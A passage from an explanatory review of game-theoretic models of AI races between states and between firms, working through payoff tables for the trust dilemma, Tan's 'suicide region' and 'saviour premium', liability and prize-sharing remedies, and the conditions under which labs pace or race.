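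Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states put their own survival first, but argue that these same assumptions make the race a threat to survival. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack American data centres and chip factories before the United States built superintelligence. A lead would be decisive only if capabilities improved very quickly, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. Such quick improvement would leave little time to learn how to control the AI. Even if the United States succeeded, the few people in charge of the project could dominate the country too, ending the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

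A state has to avoid all three dangers to get what it wants. If each independently had a one-in-five chance of ruining the project, the chance of success would be 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate these chances and take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

They also give an example in which a state would build anyway. The United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it stops, China will build one, which would either escape control or put America at China's mercy. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build. But some people consider extinction worse than conquest. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.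 Leaving aside the benefits of success, a government that considered extinction more than twice as bad as conquest would stop if China were certain to control its AI.

A treaty that reduced the 20 per cent to less than 10 would also reverse the decision. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, their term for a coordination game in which both sides prefer joint restraint. They think inspectors could verify compliance with such a treaty, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. This description fits a secret government project better than it fits companies that sell each version of their AI while developing the next.

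### How much trust restraint requires

A small game shows when a race between states is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a coordination game. Each state gets 0 if both hold back, 100 if it wins, −100 if it loses and −1,000 if there is a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The risk of catastrophe is the same whether one state races or both do, unlike in the earlier example of two states.

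| Risk of catastrophe | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race: +45; hold back: 0 | Race: −50; hold back: −145 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | Race: −10; hold back: 0 | Race: −100; hold back: −190 | Coordination game |
| 20% | Race: −120; hold back: 0 | Race: −200; hold back: −280 | Coordination game |

The change occurs when the risk is 100/1,100, or about 9.1 per cent. This is the lone developer's break-even risk, because a state whose rival holds back is in the same position as a lone developer. It does not depend on how bad losing would be.

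As in the earlier example, racing back is always better if the rival races and a second racer adds no risk. But a state rarely knows what its rival will do. The more it fears a catastrophe, the less sure it needs to be that the rival will hold back before doing so itself, while fear of losing to the rival makes it need to be more sure. At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, that threshold would fall to 4 per cent. If instead losing were as bad as the original catastrophe, at −1,000, it would rise to 79 per cent.

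This changes if a second racer adds enough risk. When a lone racer runs a 20 per cent risk, the state that holds back expects −280. Racing back is worse than that if it raises the total risk above 28 per cent, an increase of more than eight percentage points. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, an increase of less than one point would be enough.

### Changing the rival's mind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma between two states. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because it could cause catastrophes, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. For instance, a rival only slightly behind could defend itself or steal the winning model.

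Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their numbers, a state does better by racing if its rival races, and equally well either way if its rival holds back, so any doubt that the rival will hold back is still a reason to race. They leave out the possibility that extinction is much worse than a rival's victory. Including it would strengthen their case.

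Their better argument is that a state's choice affects what its rival does. Racing may convince the rival that it has to race too. In the game above, a risk of 5 per cent produces a prisoner's dilemma, so a state with no influence over its rival should race. Suppose instead that the rival is 90 per cent likely to hold back if the state does, but only 20 per cent likely if the state races. Racing is then worth −31 on average and holding back −14.5, so holding back is better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is certain to race regardless, so they take no position on what a state should do in that case.

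Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has instead pointed to a plan by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The plan shows that one large company wants superintelligence, but not that the Chinese government would refuse a mutual halt.

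### Accelerating once or many times

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the research organisation RAND, found a similar dividing line in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their game, someone is certain to build AGI, and two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one with fewer precautions. The first to finish gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to finish first, but a country at the normal pace has only a probability *x* of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both face an expected loss *c* from the danger.

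A country that accelerates while its rival does not therefore raises its chance of finishing first from one half to 1 − *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a coordination game if *c* is larger. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 24. With a catastrophe that costs 1,000, the game changes when acceleration carries a risk of 2.4 per cent. This is lower than 9.1 per cent because the country at the normal pace might still win, and losing is less terrible.

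As in the simpler game, a country whose rival accelerates should accelerate too, because it will bear the cost *c* anyway. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could change if a second accelerating country increased the danger. In the example, the second country would have to add more than 2.4 percentage points to the risk.

They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning income from lesser AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 15, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In each round without AGI, each country earns 2 if both keep to the normal pace and 1 if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone earns 3. The countries agree that if either accelerates, both will do so from then on.

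If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 78 and breaking it about 58. If the chance is 90 per cent, keeping it is worth about 60 and breaking it about 67. The threat of retaliation can sustain restraint while AGI is far off, but it deters less when few rounds are likely to remain. A country that expects AGI soon will therefore keep the same agreement only if it fears catastrophe more.

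Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a more pessimistic result about repeated games. In his first model, the economies of the United States and China would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, and so do sudden "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. The results may differ because Root lets countries damage each other, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' model they can retaliate only by going faster. However, Root finds that existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

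### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) see the threat of sabotage as a possible source of stability. In what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They suggest methods ranging from secretly spoiling a training run to physically destroying the equipment. Katzke and Futerman count the same attacks among the dangers of a race. The threat deters a state only if it expects the attacks before it starts its project; otherwise it may go ahead and end up in a war.

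In the two-state game, a state that sees a higher risk of catastrophe can be deterred by a less reliable threat of sabotage. At a 5 per cent risk, racing alone is worth 45. If the racer loses 20 when its project is sabotaged, sabotage has to succeed at least 69 per cent of the time to deter it. At an 8 per cent risk, racing alone is worth only 12, and a success rate of 38 per cent is enough.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry out the necessary attacks without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic, but they doubt that sabotage could do more than delay AI. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers train dangerous systems without huge data centres. If states also learned to protect their projects from hackers and spies,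 missiles would be the only threat left, and a state might fire them at the wrong building. Nuclear deterrence is easier in one respect, because nuclear missiles are easier to count than AI capabilities are to measure.

### When only the leader is afraid enough

States in most of these games are equally capable. Roussel and colleagues let one be ahead, and they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Each state chooses between racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make its AI safe. Both race when the loss they fear from a catastrophe is low and pause when it is high enough. In between, they may be in a coordination game, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake, which the paper calls "subversion".

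A numerical example shows how this can happen. Winning is again worth 100 and losing −100. If both states pause or both race, the leader wins 95 per cent of the time. If only the laggard races, it has a 40 per cent chance of overtaking the leader. If only the leader races, it is certain to win. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Feared loss from a catastrophe | Leader | Laggard | Total risk |
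|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 560 | Races | Races | 15% |
| About 560 to 1,070 | Pauses | Races | 6% |
| Above about 1,070 | Pauses | Pauses | 0% |

As the feared catastrophe gets worse, the leader pauses first because it is likely to win anyway. The laggard expects to lose if it pauses, so it takes a worse catastrophe to deter it. If the loss is 1,000, for example, the laggard still races because it expects −86 from racing and −90 from pausing. Greater fear makes the world safer here, but over some range of losses only the leader pauses.

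Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is easier to sustain if the winner gains less of an advantage, or if states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. They argue that open letters and opinion polls show growing concern about losing control of AI, and that this concern makes a pause more likely to be in each state's interest. In their model, a government's estimate of the danger matters more than the public's, though voters may influence the government's estimate.

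### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan begins at a later stage, when two players, which could be states or companies, are both able to deploy AGI. The leader is now whichever deploys first. It pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the AI works safely, which happens with probability *p*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. If the follower gets nothing from a success, the expected payoffs are

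leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*.

The same loss appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, or equivalently when the prize *V* is greater than *I*/*p*. The size of the catastrophe does not affect this threshold, but it affects how large the prize must be for deployment to be worthwhile at all. The next table uses a cost *I* of 1 and a success probability *p* of 0.8.

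| Loss *D* | Prize that triggers deployment | Prize that makes deployment worthwhile for the leader | Prize that a social planner would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 501.25 |

With a prize of 100 and a loss of 1,000, the leader expects −121 and the follower −200. Each player would therefore rather deploy first, although both expect to be worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls the range between the trigger and the prize at which deploying becomes worthwhile the "suicide region". It covers prizes from 1.25 to 26.25 when the loss is 100, and from 1.25 to 251.25 when it is 1,000. In this model, players facing a larger catastrophe still deploy at the same trigger, but they do so at an expected loss over a wider range of prizes.

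Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy also holds back. The cost of a war therefore counts only against attacking, so a larger catastrophe is a stronger deterrent. With the same numbers, the gain that would justify a first strike rises from 26.25 to 251.25 as the loss from a war rises from 100 to 1,000. A larger catastrophe does not deter players in the AI race because Tan assumes that a player who waits will face the same danger from its rival.

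### The saviour premium

The loss no longer cancels if a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Deploying first then has an additional benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

*D* × (*p*<sub>self</sub> − *p*<sub>rival</sub>).

This premium is the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by how much the player believes it would reduce the risk. If a player thinks its AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 per cent, the premium is 10 when the loss is 100 and 100 when the loss is 1,000. Both premiums exceed the cost of deploying, so the player would deploy even if the AI had no other value. When the loss is 1,000, a perceived safety advantage of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to cover the cost.

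Fear now speeds up the race, and it most affects the players who worry most about their rivals' carelessness. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. Katzke and Futerman's example of the 10 and 20 per cent risks has the same structure.

By the same formula, a larger catastrophe restrains a player who thinks its rival's AI is safer than its own, because it thinks everyone is safer if the rival goes first. A player who thinks its rival's AI is 90 per cent likely to be safe, and its own only 80 per cent, would not deploy first for a prize below 13.75 when the loss is 100, or below 126.25 when it is 1,000. The result depends on the player's opinion of its rival, which may be wrong. If each of two players believes its own AI is safer, both have a saviour premium, although at most one of them can be right.

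### Liability and sharing the prize

Tan proposes two ways to stop players from deploying too early. One is an additional penalty on the leader if its AI fails. Because the follower does not face this penalty, it does not cancel out when a player compares leading with following. When *D* is 1,000, a penalty of 1,000 would raise the trigger from 1.25 to 251.25, the level at which deployment becomes worthwhile for a player who counts only its own loss from the catastrophe. A penalty of 2,000 would raise it to the planner's 501.25, so Tan recommends a penalty of 2*D*.

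Nobody could collect this penalty after an extinction. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In his formula, however, the developer pays the penalty only if the AI fails. A deposit that is forfeited either way needs to be only 2(1 − *p*)*D*, which is 400 in the example instead of 2,000. No developer could raise either sum if *D* were the value of everyone's lives. Tan acknowledges this, but notes that a smaller deposit would also help. A penalty of 100 that the leader pays only after a failure would raise the trigger to 26.25.

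The other remedy is to give the follower a share *S* of the prize, as a windfall clause might. The trigger then becomes

*I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*p*].

| Follower's share | Prize that triggers deployment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 |
| 10% | 1.56 |
| 25% | 2.50 |
| 40% | 6.25 |
| 49% | 62.50 |
| 50% | No prize is large enough |

Sharing does little to increase caution until the split is almost equal. The race matches the planner's caution only if the follower receives about 48.8 per cent when the loss is 100 and 49.9 per cent when it is 1,000. The original windfall clause shares far less, so it would hardly affect this race.

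Two of Tan's formal statements need correcting, although his main results survive. The corrections below are not his, but they follow from his own thresholds. His Proposition 2 gives a condition for the suicide region to exist that depends on the prize *V*, even though neither end of the region does. Comparing the trigger with the worthwhile prize, [*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*p*], gives

*D* > *SI*/[(1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)]

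when the follower's share is below one half. If the follower gets nothing, any shared loss above zero creates a suicide region. If it gets a quarter of the prize, the loss has to be above 2.5 in the example.

The trigger minus the worthwhile prize decreases as *D* increases, because the trigger stays the same while the worthwhile prize rises. Tan claims the opposite in Proposition 3 because he reversed the subtraction, but he is right that the region widens.

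### If both can wait

Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy. He leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to each player, the prize is 100 and the loss is 1,000. If both try to deploy at once, each is equally likely to be first.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −121 | −160.5 |
| Wait | 0 | −200 |

This is a coordination game. A player should deploy if its rival deploys, as Tan says, but wait if its rival waits. This holds throughout the suicide region, because Tan defines that region as the range in which the leader expects a loss. A larger feared catastrophe therefore widens both the range in which racing is disastrous and the range in which both players could agree to wait and have no reason to cheat.

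If the rival deploys, the loss still cancels, so deploying is better by 39.5 whether the loss is 1,000 or 10,000. But a larger loss makes deploying worse when the rival would have waited. With a loss of 1,000, a player should wait if it thinks the rival is at least 25 per cent likely to wait, and that threshold falls to 2 per cent with a loss of 10,000.

Abraham and colleagues found a coordination game, but Tan replies that they describe the period before a race begins, when countries can still choose to cooperate. In his model, the race is under way and each player assumes its rival will accelerate. His conclusion follows from that assumption but depends heavily on it. Tan himself drops the assumption when reliable monitoring shows that a rival is far from deployment, though he warns that monitoring could backfire near the end of the race, when a player that sees its rival about to finish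 may rush out an unsafe system.

The same assumption affects what a smaller disaster might achieve. Some people hope a "warning shot", such as an AI that causes a financial crash or cuts off power to hospitals, would frighten governments into cooperating. Tan predicts it would not slow the race unless it led to liability or prize-sharing, and could speed it up if each side trusted only its own precautions. If both players can wait, a warning shot can do more. With a prize of 100, a player that estimates the loss at 300 expects to gain 19 by deploying alone, so it will deploy whatever its rival does. If an accident convinces both players that the loss would be 1,000, each will wait as long as it is reasonably confident the other will. But if only one is convinced, that player must expect the other to deploy, and its best reply is to try to deploy first.

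## Rival firms: when shared danger makes racers slow down, 2026

Tan gives each player two options, to deploy or to wait, and a player who waits expects its rival to deploy. A firm that is still developing its AI has more options. It can move engineers and chips from speed to safety, or slow down for a few months and see whether its rivals do the same. In 2026 economists published several models of firms with such choices. In these models, a danger that threatens every firm usually gives each one some reason to hold back, but a firm does so only if its restraint changes the outcome.

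### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Investing in safety slows the firm down but makes a catastrophe less likely if it wins. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

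For a monopolist, the only downside of caution is delay, because no rival can finish first. The more rivals a firm has, the more likely one of them is to finish while the firm is being careful, in which case its caution protects nobody.

An example simpler than the paper's model shows the effect. Suppose a firm spends a share *σ* (sigma) of its resources on speed, and its AGI would cause a catastrophe with probability *σ*². The winner gains 100 if its AGI is safe, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. Firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and if the whole industry spent everything on speed, AGI would take two years on average. Each firm then raises *σ* until

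(100 − 200*σ*²) − *U* = 400*σ*²,

where *U* is the payoff it expects from staying in the race. The left side is what the firm gains by winning now instead of racing on. The right side is what extra speed costs it by making its AGI less safe.

| Firms sharing the resources | Share spent on speed | Average wait for AGI | Risk of catastrophe | Each firm's average payoff when AGI arrives | Risk if resources double |
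|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 8.0 years | 6.3% | +87.5 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 36% | 5.6 years | 12.6% | +31.1 | 12.0% |
| 3 | 39% | 5.2 years | 14.9% | +13.5 | 14.6% |
| 5 | 41% | 4.9 years | 16.7% | 0 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 42% | 4.7 years | 18.0% | −9.8 | 18.2% |

Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors identify a critical market size, five firms in their example, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Co-author Wioletta Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This resembles Tan's suicide region, but here the number of competitors determines whether firms end up in it.

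The critical size also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner. Firms that look forward to its arrival spend on speed partly out of impatience. With more resources, they can spend a larger share on safety because AGI will come soon anyway. Firms that dread its arrival go slowly partly to delay it. Extra resources shorten that delay, so these firms gain less from going slowly and shift towards speed.

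The effect is small in the example. Doubling the resources of three firms lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points, while merging them into two firms lowers it by more than two points. The result also assumes that AGI's safety depends on the share of resources spent on safety. If it depended on the amount instead, extra resources should help in larger markets too.

These firms take less risk when they have more to lose. If each of three firms would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 100, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 14.9 to 3.0 per cent. But the expected loss would still grow, as in the 2013 model, from about 15 to 30. The critical number of firms, in this example 3 + 2*V*/*D* for a prize *V* and a loss *D*, would fall from five to just over three. Four firms that welcomed AGI at the smaller loss would therefore dread it at the larger one, but they would still race.

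### Fewer firms, more money or a promise

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some markets. Limits on computing power, for example, reduce the risk in a crowded market but can increase it when there are only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

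A firm can also benefit from committing to go slowly. Its rivals then face less danger and less pressure, so staying in the race is worth more to them and they have less reason to hurry. A public project that puts safety first could affect private firms in the same way. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that this may explain why developers ask for regulation. A common rule would relieve the pressure on each of them to cut safety, so they could want one out of self-interest even if they aren't trying to exclude competitors.

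Gan is less hopeful about promises by a single firm. In his model, each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power for research on capabilities. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of them all. If there is none, every lab keeps a stake in the market and one also wins a prize, with better odds for labs that finish earlier. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. The necessary reduction in cumulative hazard is

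*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *N* the number of labs, *κ* (kappa) how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is impatience. The second arises because each lab counts only its own part of the harm, and the third is the prize it hopes to take from the others. With three labs, Gan's figures are 0.25, 0.50 and 7.5 per cent a month. A rule that bound all the labs would leave only the first term, because none could get ahead.

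| | Share of computing power for research | Months until AI surpasses top experts | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| A common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The months are counted from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose *κ* so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, so the table is an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast. His labs keep their own computing power when others enter, whereas the firms in the earlier table divide a fixed amount, but more competitors increase the risk in both cases.

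Gan finds that when one lab slows down a little, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the stake that each lab keeps, where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs, this is always true. With three, the prize has to be more than three times the stake, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller than that, the rivals speed up. A firm's promise to slow down is therefore most likely to lead others to slow down when it has few competitors.

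Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead firms to delay deployment as well as hurry it, because they can wait and free-ride on a rival's experiments. They expect premature deployment to be more likely when firms' technologies are similar.

### When pacing can last

The labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any moment and react to each other. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above a safety threshold, which rises at a constant speed *g* between zero (pausing) and one (racing). Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*, so that there is never any danger.

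If the firms' capabilities are *A*₁ and *A*₂, the first earns profits at a rate of

e^(*aA*₁ − *bA*₂).

*a* measures how much a firm gains from its own capability, and *b* measures how much it loses from its rival's (*α* and *β* in the paper). If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, a firm's profits rise by about 22 per cent when its own capability increases by 0.1, and fall by about 10 per cent when its rival's does. Because *a* is larger than *b*, both firms' profits rise when they advance by the same amount.

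The hazard can rise as the leader gets further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold worth the same to the firms. In one of their examples, the hazard starts at zero and grows by about 3.2 for each unit of time the firms race. The effective hazard is only 0.9, because the firms discount later profits heavily and many races end before the hazard gets very high.

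If both firms pace, their profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*). With a discount rate *r*, pacing is worth 1/[*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)] for each unit of current profit. If both race at an effective hazard *λ*, profits grow at *a* − *b* but may end at any time, so racing is worth 1/[*r* + *λ* − (*a* − *b*)]. (In this model *λ* is a hazard, not the rate of learning about safety.) Pacing is better for both when

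*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

The right side is the extra profit growth both firms get from racing together instead of pacing. Below this cutoff, a firm can do better than permanent pacing by racing, whatever its rival does, so only racing is an equilibrium. The second cutoff is (1 − *g*)*a*, which is higher because a firm that speeds up alone gains the full benefit of its own capability while its rival's capability stays the same. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the second cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing in every situation is not, because a leader at the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

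With *a* at 2, *b* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. If safety advanced at 0.8, they would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because racing would then be only slightly faster than pacing. Faster safety work therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, and so does a higher hazard. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, more patient firms also find restraint easier to sustain.

The size of the feared catastrophe matters here as well as its probability. If each firm counted its own lost profits and also an outside loss from a disaster, the case for pacing would be stronger. With an outside loss that is four times the value of pacing and grows with the firm's profits, and a discount rate of 3, pacing would be better than a joint race at any hazard above 0.1, instead of 0.5.

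### Slowing down alone

At an effective hazard of 0.9, the firms are between the cutoffs, and each firm's best choice depends on what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader's capability is 0.20, exactly at the safety threshold, and the follower's is 0.10. The discount rate is again 3. If the leader paces at 0.5 while the follower races at 1, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

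Until then, the leader's profits are safe but shrinking in relative terms, and their discounted value is (1 − e^(−0.6))/3, or about 0.150 per unit of its current profit. The value of the game the two firms play from then on is multiplied by e^(−0.6), or about 0.549. That game is worth 0.3448 if they race and 0.4 if they pace.

| Leader's choice | What happens after the follower catches up | Value to the leader |
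|---|---|---|
| Race at once | The follower never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slow down | Both race | 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.3448 = 0.3396 |
| Slow down | Both pace | 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.4 = 0.3699 |

If the follower will race for ever, the leader loses about 1.5 per cent by slowing down, because it gives up its lead for a short period of safety before the race starts again. If the follower will pace once it has caught up, slowing down is worth about 7 per cent more to the leader than racing. In this case, the leader needs to believe that the follower will stop at the threshold, but it does not need a binding treaty.

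Even firms that intend to pace may race if they have already gone too far, because the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and two equally capable firms, a joint pause is better than a race only if the firms are less than about 0.06 above the threshold. Racing from the threshold would take them past that point in about 0.12 units of time. With a hazard of 5, they would pause from up to 0.17 above the threshold. With a hazard of 100, the limit falls to 0.04, because firms that expect disaster before a pause can end have little reason to begin one.

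### How long a rival can hide its progress

A promise to match a rival's restraint is of little use if the rival can race in secret. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability becomes visible only when the firm deploys it, after a lag *L*. Profits and danger also begin at deployment. Each firm paces until it sees its rival race, then races forever.

A firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond, and keeps it afterwards. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same profits and discount rate as before, cheating is worth

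0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4*L*).

If the lag is zero, this is 0.345, the value of an open race. It rises with the lag and reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, when *L* is about 0.61. Beyond that, each firm would cheat and pacing breaks down. The same calculation at other hazards gives the longest lag that pacing can survive:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
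| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

At a discount rate of 3, a profit one unit of time later is worth only 5 per cent as much, so these units are not years. The pattern is more useful than the numbers. Firms that see little danger in racing need to observe each other almost continuously, while firms that see a great deal can tolerate some secrecy. Above a hazard of 1.0, a firm would rather pace even if its rival could never detect cheating.

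Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company, which would shorten the lag. But transparency does not guarantee restraint, because joint racing remains an equilibrium outcome in this version however short the lag and however high the hazard.

### Stopping for good

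A firm that halts development may find it hard to resume if its researchers leave or a rule forbids it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can stop only permanently. In this model, the danger comes from developing more advanced technology, not from using it, so the danger ends as soon as both firms stop. The firms keep earning profits from what they have already built.

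At each moment, a firm compares the percentage by which further progress would raise its profits with the risk of catastrophe from making that progress. If two rival firms can each see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk would outweigh the gain from advancing alone. A firm that reaches this point knows that its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop too. The result also holds for more than two firms, since each firm that stops leaves the others with fewer rivals still advancing.

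Suppose a firm's profits are proportional to 1 + *t*, where *t* is its level of technology, and fall with the square root of 1 + its rival's level. One more unit of progress then raises the firm's profits by a fraction 1/(1 + *t*), and the firm stops advancing when this fraction equals the hazard.

| Hazard per unit of progress | Firms stop at | Total risk | Best stopping point for both together | Total risk there |
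|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 59% | 4 | 33% |
| 20% | 4 | 55% | 1.5 | 26% |
| 50% | 1 | 39% | 0 | 0% |

The firms go further than is good for them jointly, because each ignores the profits it takes from the other. But they stop earlier when the danger is greater, and in this example the total risk falls as well.

When firms learn that a rival has stopped only after a delay, each wants the other to stop first. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If it is short, both eventually stop, though they may go somewhat further than they would with no delay.

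The firms also have to believe that their rivals are rational. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would stop immediately if they trusted each other, but each suspects that the other will never stop. With little trust, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race for ever, and with enough trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. Better monitoring can make things worse in the middle range. A firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for proof before it stops, and if both wait, neither stops early. If detection is faster still, this problem disappears.

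### Why Tan's players do not slow down

Fudenberg and Koh's adjustable-speed model also contains a version of Tan's result. Suppose two equally capable firms are at the safety threshold and one is certain to race. If the other slows down, it falls behind without becoming any safer, because the hazard depends on the more capable firm. The next table compares the other firm's options at different constant hazards, using the same numbers as before.

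| Hazard | Race against a racing rival | Pace against a racing rival | Both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.303 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.256 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.400 |

If a rival will race regardless, a firm does better by racing at every level of danger. A greater hazard makes both racing and pacing worse without changing which is better, much as the loss cancels in Tan's comparison of leading and following. But it does change whether the firms prefer to race together or pace together. At a hazard of 0.3 they prefer to race together, while at 5 pacing together is worth almost three times as much as racing together.

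The models therefore differ mainly in what a firm's restraint can achieve. In Tan's model, the player has only one chance and expects the worst. Waiting does not stop the rival from deploying, and nobody can undo a deployment. Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose little by testing a rival, because they can slow down slightly and speed up again if the rival does not follow. If both slow down, safety work catches up and the hazard disappears.

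The description that fits better may change during a race. Companies that release a new model every few months can observe each other and adjust, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. Tan's description would fit better if one company were about to deploy a system that could decide the outcome at once, because the others could no longer respond by changing speed.

Neither model offers much evidence for what it assumes firms believe about their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he replied "I think so". Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Both answers fit a coordination game, but firms can make such statements without committing to a pause.

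### If the firms disagree

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and agree about it. If one firm believes it is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3, the second expects a payoff of 0.435 from a joint race and 0.4 from pacing, so it will race. The first firm then does better by racing too, however high it believes the hazard to be.

In the adjustable-speed model, the danger depends only on how far the leading AI is above the threshold, not on who built it, so a firm that trusts its own AI more than its rival's gets no saviour premium. Both firms also know exactly where the threshold is, whereas real developers do not, and cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments when people were unsure where the threshold was.

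The main results about pacing concern two firms. With more firms, any one of them could pass the threshold and expose all the others to the danger, and Gan's calculations suggest that each would also have a stronger reason to pass it.

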